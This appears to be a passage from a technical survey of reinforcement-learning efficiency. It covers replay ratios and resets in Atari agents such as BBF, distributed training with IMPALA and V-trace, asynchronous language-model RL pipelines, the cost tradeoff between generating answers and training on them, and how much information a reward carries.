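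Kielak (2020) raised the replay ratio further in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, making eight updates per step, 32 times the standard rate. His version of Rainbow had a median score of 20.4% after 100,000 steps, compared with 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow baseline used by Kaiser and colleagues. (These figures use different game scores and human reference values from those given earlier for SimPLe.) Kielak's agent and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games, but Kielak's finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

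These two studies are the basis for Dorner's estimate of a more than tenfold gain from retuning Rainbow. The gain varied a good deal between games. In Alien, Kielak's agent scored 825 after 100,000 steps, while standard Rainbow was still at 766 after a million. In Crazy Climber, standard Rainbow passed the retuned agent's 100,000-step score within 500,000 steps, so the gain was less than fivefold.

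Kielak concludes that most recent gains in sample efficiency came from extra updates, not from the new methods. His case is strong for SimPLe. In his other experiment, he gave plain DQN one update per step, four times the usual number, and trained it for 2.5 million steps. It beat published results for ordinary DQN in 16 of 25 games and lost in the other 9, sometimes by a wide margin. Some of those losses may have other causes, because the two sets of results come from different code, but the losses suggest that a high replay ratio can also do harm.

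### What goes wrong at high replay ratios

An agent that starts with an empty buffer trains on its earliest steps far more than on later ones. With uniform draws of 32 steps per update, the expected number of times that it trains on the step it took at time t, out of T steps in total, is roughly

32 × replay ratio × ln(T / t)

With eight updates per step over 100,000 steps, the agent trains about 1,000 times on its 2,000th step, 177 times on its 50,000th and 27 times on its 90,000th. The earliest steps come from nearly random play, so they are also the least useful. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents overfit to this early experience and then fail to use better evidence later.

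A related problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. Researchers don't fully agree on the cause. *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"* attributes it to overfitting on the most recent data, while Nikishin and colleagues emphasise overfitting on the earliest. Both could happen in the same agent, since a network that overfits to whatever it has just seen will also overfit to its earliest data when training begins.

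The third problem is overestimated values. When the agent tries an action it has overrated, the result corrects the prediction. With many updates between steps, the error has more time to spread through the targets before new evidence arrives. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that predictions can diverge when an agent combines approximate values, bootstrapping and off-policy data, as DQN does. They prove that uniform replay of complete episodes is stable in a simplified case with linear predictions and a fixed policy. The proof doesn't cover prioritised replay, one of Rainbow's two most valuable additions.

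Nikishin and colleagues proposed fixing this by resetting part of the network to random weights at regular intervals. The buffer keeps all its experience, so the new weights can learn from early and late steps together. This improved several agents on both Atari 100k and the DeepMind Control Suite. In 2023, D'Oro and colleagues extended the idea in SR-SPR, an agent that resets its last layers completely and moves the earlier ones 20% of the way towards random values. SR-SPR could make 16 updates per step without getting worse.

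### BBF

BBF, which *Bigger, Better, Faster* describes, started from SR-SPR and a question about size. Larger networks had brought large gains in language and vision, but simply enlarging SR-SPR's network made its scores collapse. BBF uses a 15-layer network, four times its standard width, and keeps it stable through several further changes:

- Its resets move the early layers 50% of the way towards random values, and happen every 40,000 updates. At eight updates per step, that makes about 20 resets in a run.
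- Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero, discourages overfitting. It helps more at higher replay ratios.
- After each reset, the number of steps in the return falls from 10 to 3 over 10,000 updates. Long returns teach the new weights quickly, and short ones are more accurate in the end.
- Over the same period, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997. The agent first learns to look about 33 steps ahead and later about 333, going by the usual measure 1 / (1 − γ).
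- A target network, which several earlier agents on this benchmark had dropped as unnecessary, turned out to be essential with the larger network.

BBF also keeps SR-SPR's auxiliary task of predicting its own future representations, and scores much lower without it. It drops noisy networks, which had helped Rainbow over 200 million frames. Here they made no significant difference, and they multiplied the computation for each pass through the network by 2.5.

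| Agent | Updates per step | IQM on Atari 100k | Hardware and time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 1 | 18% | – |
| SR-SPR | 16 | 63% | a quarter of an A100 GPU, 24 hours |
| EfficientZero | 1.2, with batches 8 times BBF's size | 102% | 4 GPUs and about 512 processor cores, 8.5 hours |
| BBF | 8 | 105% | half an A100 GPU, 10 hours |

BBF used about 5 GPU-hours per run and SR-SPR about 6, so BBF's large lead over its predecessor didn't require more computation. Its lead over EfficientZero on this measure is too small to mean much, but EfficientZero used 34 GPU-hours and hundreds of processor cores.

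Each increase in the replay ratio still raised the scores of both BBF and SR-SPR, and BBF stayed about 45 percentage points ahead at every ratio. Going from 2 updates per step to 8 seems to add about 20 points, based on comparing the 105% here with the 84% from Feigenbaum and colleagues' reduced setting. On this benchmark, then, BBF's design changes raised the score roughly twice as much as quadrupling the number of updates.

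BBF's developers had tuned it on the 26 games of Atari 100k, so they also tested its design choices on 29 other games, where most of the choices helped even more. On all 55 games, with sticky actions, BBF roughly matched after two hours of play what DQN achieved after 256. *Bigger, Better, Faster* also reports that BBF used 500 times less data, which corresponds to DQN's full run of more than 900 hours. Both comparisons can be right if DQN hardly improved after the first 256 hours. In that case, BBF really needed about 128 times less data, and sample efficiency doubled every 14 months between the two agents, compared with every 11 months if the factor is 500.

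### Ensembles and larger networks in continuous control

Dorner found that off-policy algorithms accounted for almost all the improvements in sample efficiency, both in continuous control and on Atari. SAC, from 2018, became the standard starting point. It trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their predictions in its targets to counter overestimation. It also receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied. SAC normally makes one update per step. It averaged 552 out of 1,000 on the 20 Control Suite tasks compared earlier.

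Simply making more updates doesn't work well for SAC, because two networks aren't enough to limit the overestimation. REDQ, the agent in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021), makes 20 updates per step and trains ten Q-networks. For each target, it picks two at random and uses the lower prediction. It roughly matched the best model-based agents of its time on the MuJoCo tasks without learning a model, but it makes 200 Q-network updates per step, compared with 2 for SAC.

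BRO and SimBa, both from 2024, rely more on network design. BRO makes 10 updates per step, or 2 in a faster version, with a much larger value network than SAC's. It keeps that network stable through weight decay, resets and layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs so that large values can't build up. SimBa uses a similar but simpler method, normalising the agent's inputs and adding layer normalisation and shortcut connections. Existing algorithms such as SAC can then use larger networks without any other change. As with BBF, larger networks helped only once they were stable.

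### How much was method, tuning or computation

The sample counts for Atari allow a rough division. The table multiplies each agent's steps by its replay ratio.

| Agent | Steps per game | Updates per step | Total updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 50 million | 0.25 | 12.5 million |
| Rainbow, up to DQN's level | 1.75 million | 0.25 | 0.44 million |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 million |
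| Kielak's Rainbow | 100,000 | 8 | 0.8 million |
| BBF | 100,000 | 8 | 0.8 million |

The number of steps fell 500-fold from DQN to BBF. Rainbow accounts for a factor of 29 and later work for a factor of 17.5. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving counts equally, Rainbow's share of the gain is about 54%, or about 42% if DQN had already reached its final level after 256 hours. Rainbow's share came almost entirely from new methods, since Rainbow made no more updates per step than DQN and each update took about as long. The comparison is approximate because it combines different sets of games and different averages.

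The other half is harder to divide. BBF used 17.5 times fewer game steps than Rainbow but made nearly twice as many updates in total, each on a much larger network. Retuning alone brought a more than tenfold gain at low scores, but it left the median at about a fifth of human level, well below DQN. Agents needed resets and regularisation before they could benefit from large numbers of updates, so much of the apparent trade of computation for samples also depended on new methods.

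Some of these later gains also apply only when data are scarce. When *Bigger, Better, Faster* extended training to a million steps at two updates per step, SR-SPR lost its lead over SPR, the older agent without resets, and both stopped improving. BBF kept improving, and by a million steps it had matched Rainbow's performance after 20 million.

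## Distributed training for speed, from IMPALA to asynchronous language-model training

Replay and extra updates get more learning out of each game step. Other researchers took the opposite route and generated far more steps by running many copies of a game at once. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, which is 450 times as many and means that sample use doubled about every 7 months. In playing time, the increase is from about 39 days per game to 47.6 years. (Dorner gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames at 60 a second last 38.6 days.)

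Training still became shorter, because throughput rose even faster.

| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Speed relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 |

From DQN to MuZero, throughput doubled about every 5 months, roughly twice the rate Dorner gives for sample efficiency at DQN's score. Much of this gain came from hardware. Ape-X and R2D2 used hundreds of processor cores alongside a single GPU, and MuZero used tens of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

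The extra data did raise scores. The best median score on Atari doubled every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better algorithms and more computation, though he calls the slopes of these trends fairly uncertain.

### IMPALA's actors and learner

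Batched A2C, an early method of parallel training, plays many games in lockstep so that a GPU can choose all their actions at once, but every game then has to wait for the slowest. A3C, another early method, avoids this wait by having each worker play its own game, calculate how the weights should change and send that change to a central server. However, it makes poor use of GPUs, which work best on large batches.

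Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, separated playing from learning:

1. An actor, a program that only plays, copies the current policy from the central learner and plays a fixed number of steps with it.
2. It puts the situations, actions and rewards in a queue, along with the probability that its policy gave each action.
3. The learner takes a batch of these sequences from many actors and updates the network on a GPU.
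4. Each actor fetches the newest policy before it starts its next sequence.

IMPALA's actors keep playing during updates, and a slow game delays only its own actor. On one machine with a GPU, batched A2C processed 13,000 frames a second on a task with regular episodes, compared with 21,000 for IMPALA. On a task with slow restarts and episodes of varying length, A2C processed only 5,500 and IMPALA 24,000. Spread over 500 processors and one GPU, IMPALA reached 250,000 frames a second, compared with about 50,000 for A3C on 200 processors. Per processor, IMPALA was only about twice as fast, so much of its fivefold lead came from using more processors.

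On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, IMPALA took about 10 hours to reach the score that A3C approached after 7.5 days, and it needed less data. Using eight learner GPUs instead of one made training seven times as fast without reducing sample efficiency, since the agent reached the same final score in the same number of steps.

### V-trace and the importance ratio

The design creates policy lag, because the learner may make several updates before it trains on an actor's data. If the current policy π avoids an action that the actor's older policy μ often took, the rewards that followed that action are a poor guide to how well π would do.

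V-trace, IMPALA's correction, weights each step by its importance ratio, π(a|x) / μ(a|x), where a is the action and x the situation. It calculates a target v_s for the value of situation x_s from the next n steps:

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ γ^(t−s) × (c_s × … × c_(t−1)) × ρ_t × [r_t + γV(x_(t+1)) − V(x_t)]

The sum runs from t = s to t = s + n − 1. The term in square brackets measures how much better step t turned out than the value function had predicted. Both weights are the importance ratio with an upper limit: ρ_t = min(ρ̄, ratio) and c_t = min(c̄, ratio). For the first step, the product of c weights is empty and equals 1.

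Suppose an actor plays two steps, γ is 0.9, both limits are 1, and the value function predicts 5 for the first situation and 10 for each of the next two.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actor's policy μ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the current policy π | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Importance ratio | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ratio after the limit of 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward | 1 | 3 |
| Better than predicted by | 1 + 9 − 5 = 5 | 3 + 9 − 10 = 2 |

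The target is 5 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 8.4. With no correction it would be 11.8, which gives too much credit to a first action that the current policy takes only half as often as the policy that collected the data. With the full ratio of 3 on the second step it would be 10.2. When the two policies are the same, every ratio is 1 and V-trace gives the ordinary multi-step return.

The limit on ρ determines which policy's values the agent learns. If μ moves left 50% of the time and π moves left 90% of the time, then with a limit of 1 the agent learns the values of a policy that moves left 83% of the time. The limit on c affects only how fast the values settle and how noisy the targets are. Without that limit, twenty successive ratios of 1.5 would multiply to more than 3,300, and a single sequence could dominate a batch. To update the policy, the learner multiplies each action's advantage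 by ρ.

Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100 on ρ, and 1 worked best. They also trained agents without correction on five tasks. On a laser-tag task, the uncorrected agent scored 5.0, against 31.3 with V-trace. They then increased the lag by drawing half of each batch from a replay buffer. This raised V-trace's scores and lowered the uncorrected agent's on all five tasks. Without replay, a simpler method that uses the ratio only when updating the policy did about as well as V-trace, but with replay it fell behind on four of the five tasks.

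### Ape-X, R2D2 and SEED RL

*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) applied the same division of labour to the DQN family. In its system, Ape-X, 360 actors fill one shared replay buffer, and a single learner draws the steps with the largest errors. Because Q-learning can use data from other policies, each actor can explore at a different rate, from 40% random moves to less than 0.1%.

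Ape-X reached a median score of 434% on Atari in 5 days, compared with Rainbow's 223% in 10 days, but it used 114 times as many frames. Its actors produced about 12,500 steps a second and its learner trained on about 9,700, so the learner trained on each step less than once on average, while DQN used each about eight times. When Horgan and colleagues increased the number of actors from 8 to 256 without changing the number of updates, scores rose consistently because the learner had more experience to choose from.

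R2D2 kept this arrangement and gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. In IMPALA, as *SRL* (2023) describes it, the machines that run the games also choose the actions. SEED RL instead chooses them on the central chips that train the network, so the game machines no longer need copies of a large network, and only situations and actions travel between machines. The survey *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that this cut costs by 40% to 80%. According to Dorner, SEED RL could process a billion frames of a three-dimensional game for $25.

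### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Two 2019 projects took this approach furthest. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five that lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 agent steps. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II. The figure for the amount of Dota play comes from OpenAI (2019). The other figures come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues).

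| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 1 to 3 million steps | 512 sequences of steps, for each of 12 agents |
| Duration | 180 days of training over 10 months | 44 days |
| Amount of play | about 45,000 years | very roughly 1,100 years per agent |
| Computation | 770 petaflop/s-days | 384 TPUs throughout |
| Result | beat the world champions 2–0 | above 99.8% of ranked human players |

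A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The estimate of AlphaStar's play assumes that its learner processed 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice. It also assumes that steps were 370 milliseconds apart, the average delay between AlphaStar's observations. The Register (2019) calculated that renting AlphaStar's 384 TPUs for the 44 days would cost about $3.2 million at Google's cloud prices.

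OpenAI found that Dota mainly required scale, not the new algorithms it had expected to need. Its agent, OpenAI Five, lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the champions in 2019 after eight times as much training computation, though it played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 characters. Training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days, more than the final method needed, because the game and the network kept changing. Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent from the start with the final settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

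Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a good player rather than random play and had to make it excellent, so AlphaStar's amount of play is not directly comparable with OpenAI Five's.

AlphaStar used V-trace to update its policy but not its value function. In StarCraft, many different commands have nearly the same effect, so V-trace often discards useful evidence about a situation's value when the ratio is low. In a smaller test against fixed opponents, the agent won 49% of its games when it used V-trace for both and 73% when it used V-trace only for the policy.

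### What stale data, reuse and larger batches cost

Berner and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this kind of training more directly than most. At first, their actors sent complete games to the learner, so the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old. Updates based on such data were often useless or harmful. In the final system, actors sent data after every 256 steps, about once a minute.

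They then deliberately added delay in small runs covering about the first week of training. The learner published a new version of the policy every 32 updates, and using data about 8 versions older slowed learning significantly. The final system kept the lag between 0 and 1 version.

Reusing data also slowed learning. Training on each step two or three times roughly doubled the number of policy versions needed to reach a given skill, and training on each step eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently at all. With two or three uses, each version needed only a half to a third as much new play, so reuse saved at most about a third of the samples while doubling the computation spent on updates.

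BBF, by contrast, gained from eight updates per step. It learns action values from old data and regularly resets its network, while OpenAI Five used PPO, which tolerates only slightly outdated data. Berner and colleagues suggested that methods more robust to outdated data might help, and AlphaStar, which used V-trace, trained on each sequence twice. The OpenAI Five measurements also cover only the early part of training.

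Larger batches shortened training but used more samples. Increasing the batch size eightfold, from 123,000 to 983,000 steps, made early learning only about 2.5 times as fast, so the agent needed about 3.2 times as much play to reach the same skill. Berner and colleagues thought this was worthwhile because two months of training would have taken five or more with the smaller batch. They also saw signs that the speed-up grows as the agent improves.

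### The same design in language-model training

In synchronous training, a language model finishes a whole batch of answers before each update. Gholipour and colleagues found that generating answers took 49% of the time per update on a workload with fairly short answers, and they cite studies with long answers in which it takes over 90%. The update can't start until the longest answer is finished. If eight GPUs each generate one answer, and seven finish in one minute while the last takes four, the GPUs are busy for only 11 of 32 GPU-minutes. Batched A2C had the same problem with slow games.

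The remedy is also the same, with some GPUs (the generators) only writing answers and others (the trainers) only updating the weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this arrangement. In the more common one, the generators complete a large batch of answers, and the trainers split it into k smaller batches for k successive updates, much as DeepSeek did with k = 16 for R1-Zero.

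The other version, *PipelineRL* (2025), replaces the weights while the generators are still writing their answers. If six updates happen during an answer, its first tokens come from a policy that is six versions old by the time the answer is finished, and its last tokens come from a nearly current one. IMPALA's actors instead finish each sequence with the policy they started with. PipelineRL's generators also start a new answer as soon as one finishes, so each GPU always has a full batch of answers to work on.

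One complication is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it before each token. After the weights change, the cache still holds the old model's results. Recomputing it would fix this but reduce throughput somewhat. According to *PipelineRL*, the advantage should also be smaller at both extremes of scale. With few GPUs, each has plenty of answers to generate anyway, and with very many, the time needed to generate a single answer becomes the limit.

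Khatri and colleagues limited the lag by making the trainers wait once they were k updates ahead of the generators. In tests on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, *PipelineRL* was much more compute-efficient than the batch-splitting version, mainly because GPUs were idle less, and it reached a similar or slightly higher ceiling. A maximum lag of 8 updates worked best, although an appendix reports that lags of 4 and 8 performed equally well. This limit is much tighter than a lag of 8 policy versions in OpenAI Five, which spanned 256 updates. However, the two systems' updates differ too much in size for this comparison to show which system tolerates old data better.

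Khatri and colleagues' final training method, ScaleRL, also corrects for lag as V-trace does for the policy, by multiplying each token's contribution by its importance ratio, up to a fixed limit. It has no value function, so it needs no equivalent of the c weights. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids the very large ratios that can arise when one ratio covers a whole long answer. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000.

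Language models add a source of error unrelated to lag. Generators and trainers run different software, optimised for different work, and can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The importance ratio then differs from 1 even though the policy has not changed. ScaleRL reduces the mismatch by calculating the last layer at higher precision in both the generator and the trainer.

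### How much idle time is left to remove

*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the waiting that remains in asynchronous training. It reports that GPUs can still stand idle for up to 60% of each training step, measured with a 4-billion-parameter model on 8 GPUs. Many systems allow a lag of only one update, which is too little to keep the GPUs busy while the longest answers finish. Allowing more lag reduces the idle time, but with diminishing returns, and too much lag makes training unstable.

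ReFlow fills the gaps by training partly on recent answers from a replay buffer, and moves GPUs between generating and training within seconds as the workload changes. On clusters of up to 128 GPUs, its training throughput was up to 2.06 times that of existing synchronous and asynchronous systems, and the final models were comparable or better. The throughput figure probably counts replayed answers, in which case the rate of new answers rose by less.

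If GPUs are idle 60% of the time, removing all the waiting makes training at most 2.5 times as fast on the same hardware. The 1,900-fold increase on Atari depended on more processors and faster chips. Adding hardware to language-model training also shortens a run, but it doesn't reduce the computation the run needs.

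## Saving samples versus saving compute when the model generates its own data

A step of play in an Atari emulator takes almost no compute. At IMPALA's speed on one machine, the 400,000 frames of Atari 100k would take 19 seconds, whereas BBF trains on them for 10 hours. Experience is harder to collect on a real robot, which moves in real time, wears out, and needs someone to pick it up when it falls. If it chooses ten actions a second, 100,000 steps take nearly three hours, and DQN's 50 million steps would take 58 days.

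*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) combines data and computation into one budget, using a coefficient δ to weight data relative to computation. δ is close to zero for an emulator and large for a robot. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) reports that the best balance between data and computation shifts predictably as budgets grow, so runs with small budgets can show how to divide a larger one.

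A language model generates its own samples, so generating answers and updating the model use the same chips. Halving the number of answers may therefore reduce or increase the total compute used in training, depending on how many extra updates are needed to make up for the missing answers. A board-game program that searches before every move of self-play faces a similar tradeoff.

### How much training time goes on generating answers

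Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took up 49% of the training step for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 16 processors with prompt and answer lengths from real traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share rose to 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. Other studies they cite report shares of about 70%, 85% and over 90%.

Answer length explains much of this range. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of training time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time also grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers, and that generation took at least half of the training time even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gholipour and colleagues also list model size,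 the resources needed to check answers and the design of the training system as factors.

Part of generation's measured share of training time is spent waiting for the slowest answers. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model finished half of its answers within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of that time, at most 1% of the answers were unfinished. Asynchronous training removes much of this waiting, which lowers generation's share without reducing the number of answers.

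Faster generation shortens only part of a training step. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). Generation had taken 65% to 72% of the step's time, so the whole step became only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast.

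### What four passes over each answer cost

A simple model of the total cost is

total cost = N × (g + k × t)

where N is the number of fresh answers, g the cost of generating one, t the cost of training on it once, and k the number of training passes over each answer. Suppose that four passes instead of one halve the number of answers needed to reach a given level. The table works this out with illustrative values of g and t, first in GPU time and then in arithmetic operations.

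| | GPU time | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating an answer (g) | 3 | 1 |
| One training pass (t) | 1 | 3 |
| One pass, N answers | N × (3 + 1) = 4N | N × (1 + 3) = 4N |
| Four passes, N/2 answers | N/2 × (3 + 4) = 3.5N | N/2 × (1 + 12) = 6.5N |
| Change in cost | −12.5% | +62.5% |

In both columns, sample efficiency has doubled. This saves an eighth of the GPU time but requires well over half as much arithmetic again.

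The break-even point depends on generation's share of the cost in ordinary one-pass training, s = g / (g + t). Training with k passes is cheaper only if it reduces the number of answers by a factor of more than

s + k × (1 − s)

With four passes, the number of answers must fall by a factor of 2.5 to break even when generation takes 49% of the time, 2 when it takes two thirds, and 1.3 when it takes 90%. Measured shares lie on both sides of two thirds, so using four passes and half as many answers would raise compute time by about a quarter on Gholipour and colleagues' shorter workload, but lower it by 35% where generation takes 90% of the time. These figures assume that the rest of each step is all training, although some of it is spent checking answers and copying weights.

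Faster generation makes reuse less worthwhile. If speculative decoding makes generation 1.77 times as fast, g falls from 3 to 1.7 in GPU time. One pass then takes 2.7N and four passes take 2.85N, so reuse slightly increases compute instead of reducing it. The gains from faster generation and reuse therefore don't simply multiply.

An improvement that halves the number of answers without adding extra passes also halves the compute. Rainbow's gain over DQN was of this kind. BBF's gain relied partly on extra updates, and a language-model method that saved samples that way would save a far smaller share of compute than of samples. RePO, which adds updates on stored answers, lengthened training by about 15%, according to Tian and colleagues, so it has to reach its target in at least 13% fewer steps to break even on training time.

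### Why GPU time and arithmetic disagree

Generating a token takes one forward pass, in which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. Training on that token takes another forward pass and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and needs about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it.

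The chip does this arithmetic much less efficiently during generation. Because the model writes one token at a time, the chip has to read all the weights from memory for every token. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If the chip reads 3 terabytes a second and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, reading the weights takes 4.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.014 milliseconds. Generating 64 answers at once lets the chip use each reading of the weights for 64 tokens, but it still calculates for only about a fifth of the time. It also has to read each answer's KV cache, which grows with the answer. *SortedRL* (2026) and *History Rhymes* both identify memory speed as the main limit on generation.

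During training, the whole answer already exists, so the chip can process thousands of the answer's tokens together each time it reads the weights. In the table's example, generation requires a third as much arithmetic as a training pass but takes three times as long, so it takes nine times as long per operation.

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so GPU time reflects their spending more closely than the number of arithmetic operations does. Operation counts are better for comparing runs on different hardware, and they show how costs would shift if engineers used chips fully during generation. Gholipour and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the chip-hours they need to reach a given quality. They warn that hours, tokens and money aren't interchangeable, since a method can save tokens and still take longer.

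### When samples become expensive again

For some tasks, running the model is only part of the work of producing a sample. An agent that writes software may run a slow test suite after each attempt, and one that searches the web has to wait for pages to load. Each result also lengthens the text the model must process before its next action. Tian and colleagues note that tools can take up most of the time in such episodes. If tools raise g from 3 to 9, and four passes over each episode halve the number of episodes needed, the total falls from 10N to 6.5N, or by 35%. A system can generate other episodes while one waits for a tool, but the waiting episode still occupies memory.

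Human grading makes a language model's samples more expensive relative to training, as they are for robots. If a person's time costs ten times as much as generating an answer and training on it once, g rises from 3 to 43. The same reuse then saves 47%, close to the 50% reduction in samples. Automatic checks on long tasks can also be expensive if they require running a large program or asking another model to judge the result.

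Good tasks can run out even when answers are cheap. GRPO wastes any group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the G answers in a group are independent, the chance of this is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model has probability p of answering a task correctly, the chance that eight answers are all right or all wrong is under 1% when p is 50%, but 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. The model can't learn from such a group, so at 95% it has to generate about three groups to get one it can learn from. As the model improves, a fixed set of tasks therefore becomes less useful, and developers have to find or write harder ones, each with a reliable check.

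This adds a term M × h to the model above, where M is the number of tasks and h is the cost of preparing each one. Generating new answers to old tasks reduces M but not N. *Prompt replay* (2026) tested this by storing problems that the model solved only some of the time and returning to them later with new answers. Training wasted far fewer groups and reached high accuracy sooner, but it then levelled off and ordinary training caught up, so reusing good problems didn't replace a supply of new ones.

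### How much information a reward carries

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that even a sample that takes little compute to generate may teach a language model very little. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token by predicting the next one in existing text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information (one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers). Later in pretraining, the model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates the new information at about 3 bits per token.

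A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most 1 bit of information, however long the answer is. Ord assumes 10,000 tokens per answer for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million tokens for long agent tasks, which gives at most 0.000001. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining, and that the gap will grow as tasks get longer.

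Length is only one part of the calculation:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Longer answers reduce the number of samples per FLOP. The bits per sample depend on how often the model succeeds, because a result that was almost certain in advance tells it little. For a success rate p, the most that a right-or-wrong reward can carry is its entropy:

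H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A reward provides 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit of information at a 50% success rate, but only 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.08 bits at 1%. Showing the model the correct answer instead provides −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%. The correct answer is therefore about 80 times as informative as a reward at a 1% success rate, and equally informative at 50%.

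GRPO may get less than the 0.08 bits, because at a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 spends four fifths of its training below a 10% success rate. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

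### Whether bits measure what the model learns

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that much of the information in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post responding to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the second point its main objection. It accepts their calculation but argues that nearly all of the information in a reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining concerns other things. This would explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. The post also says that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, although it gives feedback on every token. It presents these ideas as speculation and reports no experiments.

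Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained just 13 added numbers, which adjust its weights in directions fixed beforehand. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it only to 83%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. Training used 90,000 answers, whose rewards could have carried about 39,000 bits even at the final success rate. The large gain therefore needed very little information, far less than the rewards could have supplied.

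Some of that gain may come from learning how to present answers. In another of the paper's comparisons, which uses a different training setup, the same model scores 88% on GSM8K before any training. But across six mathematics benchmarks, some much harder than GSM8K, training only 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from training all the weights. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The comparison with imitation isn't entirely even, because the worked solutions didn't come from the model being trained.

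Methods that grade every token test Ord's argument by increasing the feedback per answer. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer and a teacher model assesses each token, so a 10,000-token answer brings thousands of times as much feedback as a single reward. The reported gains are much smaller than they should be if bits of feedback determined the speed of learning. *SRPO* (2026) reports 10 to 100 times fewer updates. Ko (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, reports 6.7 to 12 times greater sample efficiency than recent reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines needed 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920 to reach 70% on the 2024 AIME, according to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*.

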